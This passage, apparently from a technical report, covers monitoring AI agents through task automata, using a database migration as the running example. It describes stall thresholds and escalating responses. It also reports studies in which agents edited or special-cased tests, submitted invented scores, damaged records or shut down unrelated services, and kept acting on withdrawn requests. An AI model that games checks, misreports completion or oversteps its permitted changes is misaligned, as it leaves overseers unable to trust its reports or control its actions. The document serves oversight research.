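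The last signal is a series of successful actions that never trigger a transition. This is typical of a sidetrack, but careful preparation produces it too. The table compares three agents that have each spent seven steps in $q_1$ since the disk filled.

| | Retrying the tool | Tidying up | Adding the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reads the manual, runs the migration tool six times | Cleans logs, copies the backup, writes a guide | Reads the disk manual, then finds, formats and attaches the spare disk |
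| Failed attempts at *m* | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful actions with no transition | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Distance | 4 | 4 | 4 until the last step, then 3 |
| Diagnosis | stalled | sidetracked | preparing |

One step earlier, the numbers for the second and third agents would have been identical. To tell the agents apart, the monitor has to check whether their actions affect anything the migration needs. The world model lists space on the new server as a requirement, so formatting a disk for that server is relevant and cleaning the old server's logs isn't. The distance would also fall sooner if the model treated finding, formatting and attaching the disk as separate actions.

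Legitimate preparation can also look like a stall. An agent waiting for the new server to restart may send the same query every minute and get the same error each time. The monitor could allow this for, say, twenty minutes. A missed event also looks like a stall, so the monitor should check directly whether the records have moved before concluding that the agent is stuck.

### Setting a threshold

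Suppose that in healthy runs the automaton leaves its current state with probability 0.2 at each step, so an average stay lasts five steps. The chance that a healthy agent goes $k$ steps without a transition is $0.8^k$. For 14 steps,

$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$$

An alarm after 14 steps therefore goes off wrongly in about 4.4% of healthy stays. But the migration passes through four states before it finishes, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run is $1 - (1 - 0.044)^4$, or about 16.5%. The last column of the table assumes that the agent gets stuck permanently in one stay out of ten.

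| Alarm after | Healthy stays with a false alarm | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 21.0% | 61% | 35% |
| 14 steps | 4.4% | 16.5% | 72% |
| 20 steps | 1.2% | 4.5% | 91% |
| 30 steps | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99% |

Waiting for 20 steps instead of 14 removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms, but a stuck agent wastes six more steps before anyone responds. The right threshold depends on what the agent is doing, because six database queries take almost no time, while six attempts to copy the whole database could take a day.

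The time an agent spends in a state doesn't follow this formula exactly. A backup may take two steps and a migration thirty, so each state needs its own threshold, preferably one based on past runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to set the threshold without assuming how long healthy stays last. It uses the highest score each successful run reached, because a single crossing at any step raises an alarm. For the migration, the score could be the number of steps since the distance last fell.

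The method then picks a threshold from these maximum scores. For example, a company that wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of successful runs will raise an alarm needs at least 59 successful runs, since $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score in any of them. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never goes off.

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the old ones, and a run with a broken plan doesn't resemble a smooth one. The company should therefore calibrate on runs in which the agent needed a repair and completed it. Few companies will have 59 such runs for a single task. Those with fewer could pool runs from similar tasks, but the guarantee would then be only approximate.

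False-alarm rates also need a stated period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes limits on false alarms up to a chosen horizon from limits over an entire stream of data. A rate per run suits a migration that ends, but an agent that works all year needs a limit over a fixed period, such as a month.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and delay on four agent benchmarks. They trained a small neural network to predict failure from the steps so far, and set its threshold to give false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. It caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, two simpler methods caught at least 81% of failures, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to save much of it. Training the network to look further ahead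 gave earlier warnings, but it caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

### When a repair makes the remaining work longer

When the disk fills, the distance from $q_1$ rises from 3 to 4. The agent now has to achieve two things before the automaton moves, adding the disk and migrating the records. If each still has a probability of 0.2 per step, the chance that a healthy agent is still in $q_1$ after 14 steps is

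$$0.8^{14} + 14 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{13} \approx 0.20$$

The same threshold now gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy stays instead of 4.4%. Raising the threshold to 23 steps would lower the rate to 4.0%, but a better choice is to count steps since the distance last reached a new low. The count then restarts when the agent adds the disk, and 14 steps remains a reasonable limit for each part of the work.

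The monitor has to reset its record of the lowest distance when the disk fills, or the later fall from 4 to 3 wouldn't count as progress. It should reset the record only when something outside the agent's control has made the task longer. If the agent adds the disk, removes it and adds it again, the distance goes from 4 to 3 to 4 to 3, but only the first fall is a new low. A rise that the agent caused should trigger a separate alert.

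Because new obstacles could keep resetting the count, the monitor also needs a limit on the whole job that no repair can reset. Agent frameworks commonly offer limits on turns, time, retries and spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that a loop can continue indefinitely if none of these limits covers it. For example, a limit on retries inside one tool call doesn't stop an agent that keeps making new calls.

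An accepted repair also comes with a predicted schedule. If the world model predicted that the agent would attach the disk by the third step and the disk is still unattached at the tenth, the delay justifies a closer check, even though the general threshold is 14 steps.

### Measuring progress inside one state

Copying ten million records may take hours, and the automaton stays in $q_1$ the whole time. A monitor can distinguish a slow migration from a stopped one by tracking the share of records copied.

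Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build such measures into LTLf. Each event gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "eventually" takes the highest value reached so far:

$$[\![\neg\varphi]\!] = 1 - [\![\varphi]\!], \qquad [\![\varphi \wedge \psi]\!] = \min\big([\![\varphi]\!], [\![\psi]\!]\big), \qquad [\![\mathbf{F}\,m]\!] = \max_i m_i$$

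Here $m_i$ is the value of *m* at step $i$. If *m* is the share of records on the new server, and the agent has copied 60% of them, $\mathbf{F}\,m$ is 0.6. The monitor stores these minimums and maximums in registers and updates them after each step. If $\mathbf{F}\,m$ stays at 0.6 for an hour, the migration has probably stopped.

The value of the whole task is much less useful. The formula joins its four milestones with "and", so its value can't be higher than that of the least complete one. The task's value stays at 0 until the first customer gets an email, even if the migration is finished. A migration monitor should therefore display the value for the next required event. It should also show the current share of records, because the maximum stays at 0.6 even if the agent deletes everything it has copied. The maximum is still useful because an agent can't raise it by repeatedly deleting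 and recopying the same records.

Adalat and Belardinelli designed their monitors for training agents, and their experiments didn't test whether graded values help anyone detect a stall. In eleven of twelve simulated environments, agents trained with graded values completed more of the task than agents trained with true-or-false values, though several of the differences were tiny. The largest difference was in swinging up a two-part pendulum, where completion rose from 4.8% to 94.8%. Hand-written rewards did better than graded values in nine of the twelve environments.

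Someone has to define the graded value for each event, and many events have no obvious quantity to count. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns the values from 350 recordings of a simulated robot arm, labelled with which events were true at each moment. The system learned to recognise each event, such as "the robot is holding the red block", and to estimate how close the robot was to making it true or false.

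For each transition out of the reward machine's current state, the system estimates how close the robot is to triggering it and how valuable the next state would be. It combines these estimates and uses the best result across the transitions as its measure of progress. With this measure, the robot could learn behaviours that didn't appear in any recording, while methods that didn't break tasks into events failed.

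A company could train a similar estimator for *m* on its old migration logs, but the estimates would be least reliable after an unusual failure. If the disk never filled in any of the old runs, the estimator would not have learned that a full disk is an obstacle, and might estimate that the agent was one step from success.

### LivePlan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested LivePlan, a complete system for detecting and correcting such problems. LivePlan monitors a coding agent as it fixes reported software faults and sorts its actions into four phases: navigating the code, reproducing the fault, patching it and validating the patch. It also draws a graph of the actions, in which a return to an earlier action forms a loop.

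Fixed rules check each proposed action before it runs. LivePlan blocks an action if the agent is skipping a phase, for instance by submitting a patch it hasn't validated, or if its actions or reasoning are stuck in a loop. For milder problems, such as revisiting an earlier action or spending too long in one phase, LivePlan lets the action run and adds advice. The advice comes from a stored message or from a second, stronger language model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps.

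The limit for one phase is seven steps. In runs without LivePlan, the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent fixed the fault and 7.61 when it didn't. Those averages are close, so many successful runs probably exceed the limit. It makes sense that LivePlan gives only advice when that happens.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with three alternatives on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software faults. One used only the stored messages. Another consulted the advisor every five steps, whether or not anything was wrong. The third, SAGE, used full replanning, in which the advisor reads a finished run and writes a new plan, and the agent starts over. The table shows the share of faults fixed.

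| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.76% | 13.17% | 52.5% |
| Full replanning | 18.79% | 18.18% | 50.38% |
| Stored messages only | 25.00% | 18.94% | 54.17% |
| Advice every five steps | 28.79% | 26.14% | 54.54% |
| LivePlan | 34.09% | 28.41% | 57.95% |

LivePlan did better than periodic advice because it caused fewer failures. With DeepSeek-V3, periodic advice rescued 35 runs that had failed without help, and LivePlan rescued 33. But periodic advice also caused 16 runs to fail that had succeeded without help, compared with two for LivePlan. The pattern was similar for the other models. In one run, the agent had just found the fault when the periodic advisor told it to keep exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, the agent had decided to stop.

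Full replanning ruined even more runs with DeepSeek-V3. In one run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new plan included an edit to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

Some of LivePlan's measured gain may be luck, because the same agent can fix a fault on one attempt and miss it on the next. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where two unaided runs had given the same result. LivePlan still came first with every model, but its gains over the unaided agent shrank by more than a third. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat periodic advice by only half a percentage point.

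The three models are no longer among the strongest. The gain was smallest for MiniMax-M2.5, which performed best without help, so current models may benefit less.

LivePlan also tracks generic phases of coding, not an approved task. It can detect that an agent skipped validation, but it has no record of which validation the overseer required. Such a monitor would probably not flag the agent that copied its backup, confirmed that the copy opened, and closed the job, because that agent made a change and then checked it. A monitor for the migration could borrow LivePlan's rules for loops and long phases but use the task automaton to define progress.

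### Recovery triggered by low progress

*ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025) uses a language model instead of fixed rules to score each step's progress from 0 to 10. While the task is going well, the agent makes small adjustments to its instructions every three steps. After five consecutive scores below 4, it diagnoses the cause and writes a new plan. It then follows that plan for five steps before the system makes further changes, because low scores left over from the failed approach could otherwise disrupt the new one.

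On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-5 alone succeeded 46.3% of the time. Small adjustments raised this to 69.4%, and adding the new plans raised it to 88.1%. The simulator determined success, so mistakes by the scoring model couldn't inflate the results. The experiments didn't include a version that replanned on a fixed schedule, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from replanning at the right moment.

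Kadu and Krishnan estimate that about 3% of scores are wrong, and they add the error rates for five scores to get an upper limit of 15% on the chance of a false trigger. That limit is higher than necessary for an agent whose steps all deserve high scores. A false trigger would require all five scores to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 3% for any given five steps. Legitimate preparation is a bigger worry, because an agent that spends five steps reading manuals may earn five low scores without any scoring error.

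### Automata learned from past runs

A company could learn an automaton from old runs and look for runs that don't fit it, instead of asking an overseer what the task requires. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve public collections of agent runs. Each automaton has a starting state and one state for each kind of action, such as "search" or "edit". An arrow leads from one action to another if the second followed the first in the recorded runs, although the method drops most arrows for pairs that occurred only once. The automata have between 7 and 43 states.

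Whether a run fits the automaton barely predicts whether it succeeds. Cho and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Fit alone scored about 0.50, no better than chance, because failed runs use the same sequences of actions as successful ones. Measures such as how often an agent visits each state and how many unlikely transitions it makes between states scored much higher, up to 0.94 for complete runs.

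The live monitor used a simple rule that raised an alarm when the agent repeated itself too much. On one set of coding runs, the alarm went off on average 32% of the way through and was correct 85.9% of the time. An alarm on every run would have been almost as accurate, because 84.3% of all the runs failed. Ranking partial runs by risk gave an AUROC of only 0.66 at the quarter mark.

An automaton learned from past runs flags unusual runs, whether or not they are approved. If agents at the company have always skipped verification, it won't flag a run that skips it. If no agent has added a spare disk before, it will flag that step even though the task needs it. An earlier web version of *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) acknowledges that a run can follow familiar patterns without being legitimate.

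The two kinds of automaton work well together. Huang and colleagues also learned an automaton from past runs, estimated the risk of failure in each state, and ran it alongside a rule that agents must read something between any two writes. In one state, the estimated risk was 9.8% for runs that were obeying the rule and 30.8% for runs that had broken it. They then checked 359 retail runs against five specific rules. Of the 265 runs the benchmark counted as successes, 21 had broken at least one rule.

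### Goal drift

Researchers use "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In the paper's example, a search agent needs an actress's name to answer a question about her. Its first search, about a film, finds the name, but the agent then makes three more searches about the same film. Each search is sensible on its own, so a monitor that judges single actions would miss the sidetrack.

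*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two causes that need different remedies. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the model's input at later steps, so repeating the goal may help. In binding drift, the input still includes the goal, but the model connects it to the wrong object. If the migration agent is moving the records of a test database, for example, a reminder has to name the customer database and both servers. Just repeating "migrate the records" won't help.

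A new repair can also inherit the problem from the old one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models control of a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit and messages urging them to favour low emissions instead. All the models tested except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from a run where GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

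These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests an easy precaution. After a sidetrack, the agent could start its next repair in a fresh session that contains the approved task, the automaton's current state and a short list of what has failed, instead of the whole transcript.

### Choosing a response

False alarms do less harm when the response is mild, so the monitor can start with advice and escalate if nothing changes. The thresholds below use the earlier example, in which a healthy agent makes progress with probability 0.2 per step.

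| Response | Trigger | Healthy agents that reach the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 14 steps since the distance last fell, or three identical failed calls | 4.4% |
| Blocking | The next action would lead to X, repeat a failed call after advice, or report the task as complete before $q_4$ | no step limit |
| Another repair | 21 steps since the distance last fell | 0.9% |
| Pause | 28 steps, a second failed repair, or the job's total budget spent | 0.2% |
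| Re-approval | No available repair can complete the approved task | no step limit |

Advice should include the next required event and the evidence that the agent isn't getting closer to it. A stalled agent also needs to know which methods have already failed. More advice can make performance worse. Shen and colleagues tested an untrained language model as a supervisor for a team of five search agents. When it intervened every time one agent passed work to another, the team's average score fell by 7.14 points and the team took 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. After training on the results of its interventions, the same supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points.

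**Blocking.** If the agent tries to delete something before verification, the monitor should block the deletion without trying advice first. Blocking a repeated call is riskier, because the call may succeed once the server has restarted. LivePlan allows at most five blocks in a row for repeated calls, so that the monitor doesn't halt the agent. That limit shouldn't apply to the deletion. The agent should still be able to report that it can't finish, which should lead to a pause.

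If advice doesn't help, the agent should make a new plan, and the monitor should test it the same way as the first. The new plan needs a few steps to take effect before the monitor evaluates it, as in ReflexGrad. The count of failed repairs and the total budget carry over to the new plan.

A **pause** stops the agent so that a person can look at what it is doing. The coding agent that fingerprints its calls pauses when it finds a loop and asks the user whether to allow the action or stop. Permission covers one further use. Before pausing, the monitor should check that stopping is safe, because a half-finished copy may lock records that other staff need.

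**Re-approval.** Some stalls can be resolved without changing the approved task. For example, the engineer who looks into a pause may find that the migration tool lacks permission to write to the new disk. Granting that permission lets the agent continue with the task as approved. If no disk is available and the only remaining plan deletes the old database before verification, a request for re-approval goes to the overseer immediately, even if the agent has been in $q_1$ for only two steps.

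## Where the automaton and the overseer's intention differ

Suppose the transition table says exactly what the overseer wrote and the labelling function detects every event correctly. The automaton can still accept a run the overseer would reject, or give no credit for a repair the overseer would welcome. Here are six ways the migration could end after its first plan breaks:

| What happened | Events | Final state | Overseer's view |
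|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the comparison script to skip the date column, and the script passed | *b, m, v, n* | $q_4$ | not done |
| The agent's clean-up script damaged records after verification | *b, m, v, n* | $q_4$ | not done |
| The agent freed disk space by shutting down the invoicing service | *b, m, v, n* | $q_4$ | unacceptable |
| The client who ordered the migration cancelled it halfway through | *b, m, v, n* | $q_4$ | no longer wanted |
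| The agent warned customers before an outage, then migrated and verified | *b, n, m, v* | $q_3$ | done |
| A new tool migrated and verified in one step | *b, m* with *v*, *n* | $q_2$, if the trace keeps only the *m* | done |

The first four runs have the same trace as a perfect migration. An automaton's verdict depends only on the trace, so no table over these five events can distinguish them from a perfect migration. To detect the difference, the monitor needs another event or a person has to inspect the runs.

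### Hollow completion

Suppose the comparison script reports 400 mismatches, all in the date column, and two attempts to fix them fail. The agent then edits the script to ignore dates and runs it again. The approval defines *v* as "the comparison script finishes with no mismatches", so *v* correctly applies to the second run. The automaton moves to $q_3$, which lifts the ban on deleting the old database. This is a hollow completion because the agent has met the written test without achieving its purpose.

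Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, where automatic tests take the place of the comparison script. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written request, and told the agents to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by disobeying these instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the self-contained programming problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

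Few approved tasks are truly impossible, so the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) are closer to the migration. The agents worked through chains of up to seven dependent steps, and an honest solution always existed. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

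Across 13 models, the share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate jumped at five-step chains, the shortest in which agents had to finish a step whose result they couldn't check. It also rose for every model when the honest solution took more work and the shortcuts stayed the same. The two Claude models' rates rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance. A broken plan usually makes the honest solution longer too, so an overseer should probably worry most about exploits during repairs.

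*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming jobs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination and added no requirements. One agent, asked for a C compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

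Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a program's parts worked separately but failed when combined, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method, though some of it is surely ordinary bad programming. Either cause misleads an overseer who sees only the passing tests. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

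The problem also occurs in customer service. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task, contained a fault, such as a misstated policy or a claim to have done something the agent hadn't done. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

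The first remedy is to stop the agent from changing the comparison script. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, making tests read-only prevented editing and didn't hurt honest work, but agents could still write code that recognised the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. A migration agent would face the same difficulty, because it can't easily repair 400 dates without knowing which ones are wrong.

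A compromise is to let the agent use one check freely and have the monitor run a second, hidden check before it counts *v*. The hidden check should test something different from the first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little on short programming problems, where a language-model judge already caught the clear cases. The hidden tests in SpecBench revealed much more, probably because they used the features together. For the migration, comparing another thousand rows would add less than opening twenty accounts and issuing a test invoice from each.

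Safeguards can prevent most exploits with little loss of task success. Thaman limited file access, verified each step explicitly and put the checking code out of the agent's reach. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%.

An agent that stops in $q_2$ and reports 400 bad dates has done what most overseers would want, but the automaton gives it the same state as an agent that drifted from the task. Giving agents an honest way to stop can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and it requires someone to answer the requests.

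### Undone achievements

In the second run, the agent verifies the migration and then runs a script to remove duplicate customers. The script also removes real ones. Progress is permanent in the table, so the automaton stays in $q_3$. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports 18 incidents, 3.3% of its collection, in which coding agents corrupted or replaced working features while working on something else.

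The event *r*, for undoing the migration, would help only if the labelling function recognised this script as an undo. A condition on the records themselves covers any cause. Let *h* mean "the records on the new server match the version that passed verification". Unlike the five events, *h* can be true at every step. The task then becomes

$$\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,\Big(b \wedge \big(\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(m \wedge (\neg d\,\mathbf{U}\,(v \wedge (h\,\mathbf{U}\,(n \wedge h)))))\big)\Big)$$

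This is $\varphi_2$ with its last part, $\mathbf{F}\,n$, replaced by a requirement that the records stay intact until the customers have their emails. If *h* becomes false in $q_3$, the automaton returns to $q_2$, and the agent has to verify again. If the agent has already deleted the old database by then, or deletes it while *h* is false, the automaton goes to X. The automaton needs a seventh state to record that the deletion has happened.

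The new formula catches the clean-up script, but it also raises false alarms. If the new database is already in use and a customer changes their address, the records no longer match the verified version, and *h* becomes false. The monitor would have to distinguish legitimate updates from damage. Sending the automaton to X may also be too harsh, since restoring the backup could still recover the records.

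A version that needs fewer checks requires only $\mathbf{F}(n \wedge h)$, so the monitor compares the records once, when the emails go out. But by then the agent may have deleted the old database and replaced it with the damaged copy.

Re-checking all the milestones before the monitor reports completion is a useful last test under either version, but it may take hours, and some evidence may be gone by then. For instance, if the old database has been deleted, the monitor can compare the new records only with the backup. The re-check also can't detect damage that happens the next day. An overseer who needs the result to last has to specify for how long, and somebody has to keep the monitor running until then.

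### Unnamed side effects

Shutting down the invoicing service frees enough disk space for the migration. The world model predicts this correctly, and the distance to completion falls from 4 to 3, as it would if the agent attached the spare disk instead. None of the automaton's events involve invoices, so the monitor rates the two repairs as equally good.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the cause of such differences with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because an objective that covers only one part of the world gives it no reason to protect the rest.

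Office agents now make changes the user hasn't authorised fairly often. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found such changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, so meeting the goal was only weak evidence that an agent had made no unauthorised changes. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but still averaged 8.4% on tasks that were difficult for other reasons. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a run that meets the goal but also does damage a "harmful success", and warns that the finished task may reassure users who would otherwise have looked for the damage.

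*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent, trying to fix a missing file, removed the whole set of programming tools. Among reports that showed when users learned of the harm, 83% involved users noticing at once and 10% only later. The true share of late discoveries is presumably higher, because people don't report damage they haven't found.

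Adding an event for the invoicing service would fix this one case, but the agent could still shut down the payroll service. The overseer can do better by listing what the agent may change, such as the new server's disks, the backup folder and the outgoing mail queue. Let *o* mean "the agent changed something outside the list". The rule $\mathbf{G}\,\neg o$ forbids every such change, including changes to services nobody thought of. But if the overseer forgot to list the spare disk, the rule also blocks the best repair. It also permits harmful changes to listed items, such as filling the mail queue so that password resets arrive a day late.

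*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also discusses giving an agent a limited budget of change, which needs no list. The paper warns that an agent penalised for any change would also resist changes caused by people and nature. A monitor can avoid part of this problem by counting only changes made with the agent's login, but its designer still has to decide how many deleted log files equal one stopped service. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds that people welcome some side effects, and argues that an agent should consider how its actions affect others. This standard is closer to what an overseer wants, but much harder to express as a yes-or-no event.

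Sometimes the limits leave no permitted way to finish. The benchmark *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) contains tasks in which a protected item, such as another team's running job, is the only obstacle to the full goal. The best permitted outcome is to do part of the work and report the rest, so an overseer who adds limits should decide in advance what counts as a good partial result. Blocking one route isn't enough either, because according to Dantas and colleagues, the agents in the verifier-tax study often responded to a block by finding another unsafe route.

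### Outdated goals

Suppose the company is migrating the database for a client, and the client cancels the order while the agent is copying records. The agent finishes anyway and emails thousands of people about a move that isn't happening. The automaton accepts every event, even though the task no longer has a purpose.

Agents cope poorly with withdrawn requests even when they can read the withdrawal. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned automatically graded tasks into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew requirements but the final task stayed the same. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a separate study of web agents, interrupted six models partway through a task to add, revise or retract a request. Even capable agents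 often kept acting on the old assumptions.

The remedy is to write down the assumptions the approval depends on. Let *a* mean "the client's order is still open". The obvious formula, $\mathbf{G}\,a \to \varphi_2$ ("if the order stays open, complete the task"), is dangerous because once the client cancels, $\mathbf{G}\,a$ is false and the whole formula is true whatever happens next. The monitor would report the task as permanently satisfied, and the agent could delete the old database without breaking any rule.

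The milestones should lapse when the assumption fails, but the prohibitions should stay. With the two halves of $\varphi_3$ kept apart, the task becomes

$$\big(\mathbf{G}\,a \to \text{milestones}\big) \;\wedge\; \text{deletion rule} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((d \vee n) \to a\big)$$

The last part forbids deletions and notifications after a cancellation. The deletion rule alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that had already reached $q_3$ could still delete the database the client has just decided to keep. The monitor also needs a separate verdict, "approval void", so that nobody mistakes a cancelled job for a finished one or blames the agent for it. (The contracts in ContrAgent make the same distinction between a failed assumption and a violation by the agent.)

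Somebody has to connect *a* to the order system, and a clerical error there could stop a migration that is working properly. A cancelled job may also leave half the records on the new server, and the approval doesn't specify who removes them. Overseers can't list every assumption, so it makes sense to choose the few whose failure would make the result worthless, and to set an expiry date for the approval.

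### Over-strict order

The automaton can also undervalue a good repair. Suppose attaching the spare disk requires a two-hour outage, and the agent emails customers beforehand to explain the outage and the move. The automaton counts an email as progress only after verification, so the agent has to send another one then, although the overseer may think one was enough. The monitor may even count the first email as a sign of a sidetracked repair.

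If *n* counted at any time after the backup, the automaton would credit the warning, but it would also credit an email saying the migration had finished, even if the migration later failed. A separate event *w*, "customers have received a warning", is more precise, but the labelling function would then have to distinguish warnings from completion notices by their content.

The formula and the table differ on the tool that migrates and verifies in one step. The definition of "until" lets both sides come true at the same step, so $\varphi_2$ accepts *m* and *v* together, but the table has no column for that input. If the labelling function keeps only the *m*, the automaton stops in $q_2$, even though the verification it still requires has already happened. By contrast, the rule that Alamdari and colleagues use to test language models on long gaps between events, $\mathbf{F}(A \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,B)$,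 requires *B* to come at a later step than *A*.

The simplest fix is to record the tool's result as two steps, first *m* and then *v*. But the overseer may have wanted two steps because a tool that certifies its own copy provides weaker evidence than an independent script. In that case, the fast repair could satisfy the automaton without providing the verification the overseer wanted. The overseer has to specify whether verification must be done separately or only has to happen.

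Software can find some legitimate action orders automatically. Varricchione and colleagues work back from the goal to find every action that could supply each missing condition. They place each supplying action before the action that needs the condition, and add ordering constraints where a third action could undo the condition in between. Repeating this for all the alternatives gives every plan, and the reward machine accepts any of them. They prove that the best behaviour under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best behaviour under a machine built from a single plan. If the planning model includes everything relevant, the best behaviour under this machine is also the best for the task itself.

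That condition is hard to meet in an office. If the model leaves out the value of the invoicing service, the plans the method generates will include the one that shuts the service down. Allowing steps in more orders admits more bad repairs as well as more good ones.

Over-strict definitions are also a problem in practice. Cao and colleagues found task definitions in τ-bench that omitted legitimate ways for an agent to complete the task.

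### The cost of a fuller specification

Adding all of these events and conditions at once would greatly enlarge the table that the overseer is supposed to check. The original table has 36 cells. A condition such as *h* can be true or false alongside each input, so it doubles the number of columns. With *h*, *o* and *a*, the table has 288 cells even if the number of states stays at six. Software can handle a table of that size, but people already misread much smaller specifications.

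Each new rule may also reject a few repairs that the overseer would have liked. Suppose each rule wrongly rejects 3% of good repairs, independently of the others. With 20 rules, the share of good repairs that fail at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

Real rules overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, and a well-chosen rule may not reduce task success at all. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls and found that they improved success on airline tasks. Tasks in which no check blocked a call did no worse than before. In that benchmark, though, breaking a policy often corrupts the final database and so already counts as failure, which means that preventing violations is bound to show little loss of success.

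To see whether a fuller written test helps, Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to those the agent could see. On the database task, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. More detail seems to help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know what matters, but to help little when the work is too hard for it.

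Human review is the only remedy here that can catch problems nobody defined as events in advance. An overseer who looks at the invoicing service will see that it is down, even if the automaton's alphabet has no event for that. Reviewing every milestone would bring back the delays that made a fixed list of steps impractical, so the overseer should review the work just before a mistake would become permanent. In the migration, that is before the agent deletes the old database or sends the emails. The table needs one more event, "the overseer has accepted the results", and a rule that the agent may do neither until that event has occurred.

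The reviewer should see any edits to the comparison script, a list of everything the agent changed, and whether the order is still open. A log showing only *b, m, v* gives the reviewer no more information than the automaton had. A language model can do a first pass but not the full review. The model-based monitors Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from larger software projects.

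### Training on the automaton, or telling the agent its state

So far, the automaton has played no part in the agent's training. Suppose the company now trains its next agent with a reward of 1 for reaching $q_4$ and a discount factor of 0.9. An honest repair takes 12 steps and earns a discounted reward of $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31. Editing the comparison script takes five steps and earns $0.9^{4}$, or about 0.66. Training would therefore favour the edit, making the agent more likely to exploit a gap that it might otherwise have found only by chance.

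Thaman found a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

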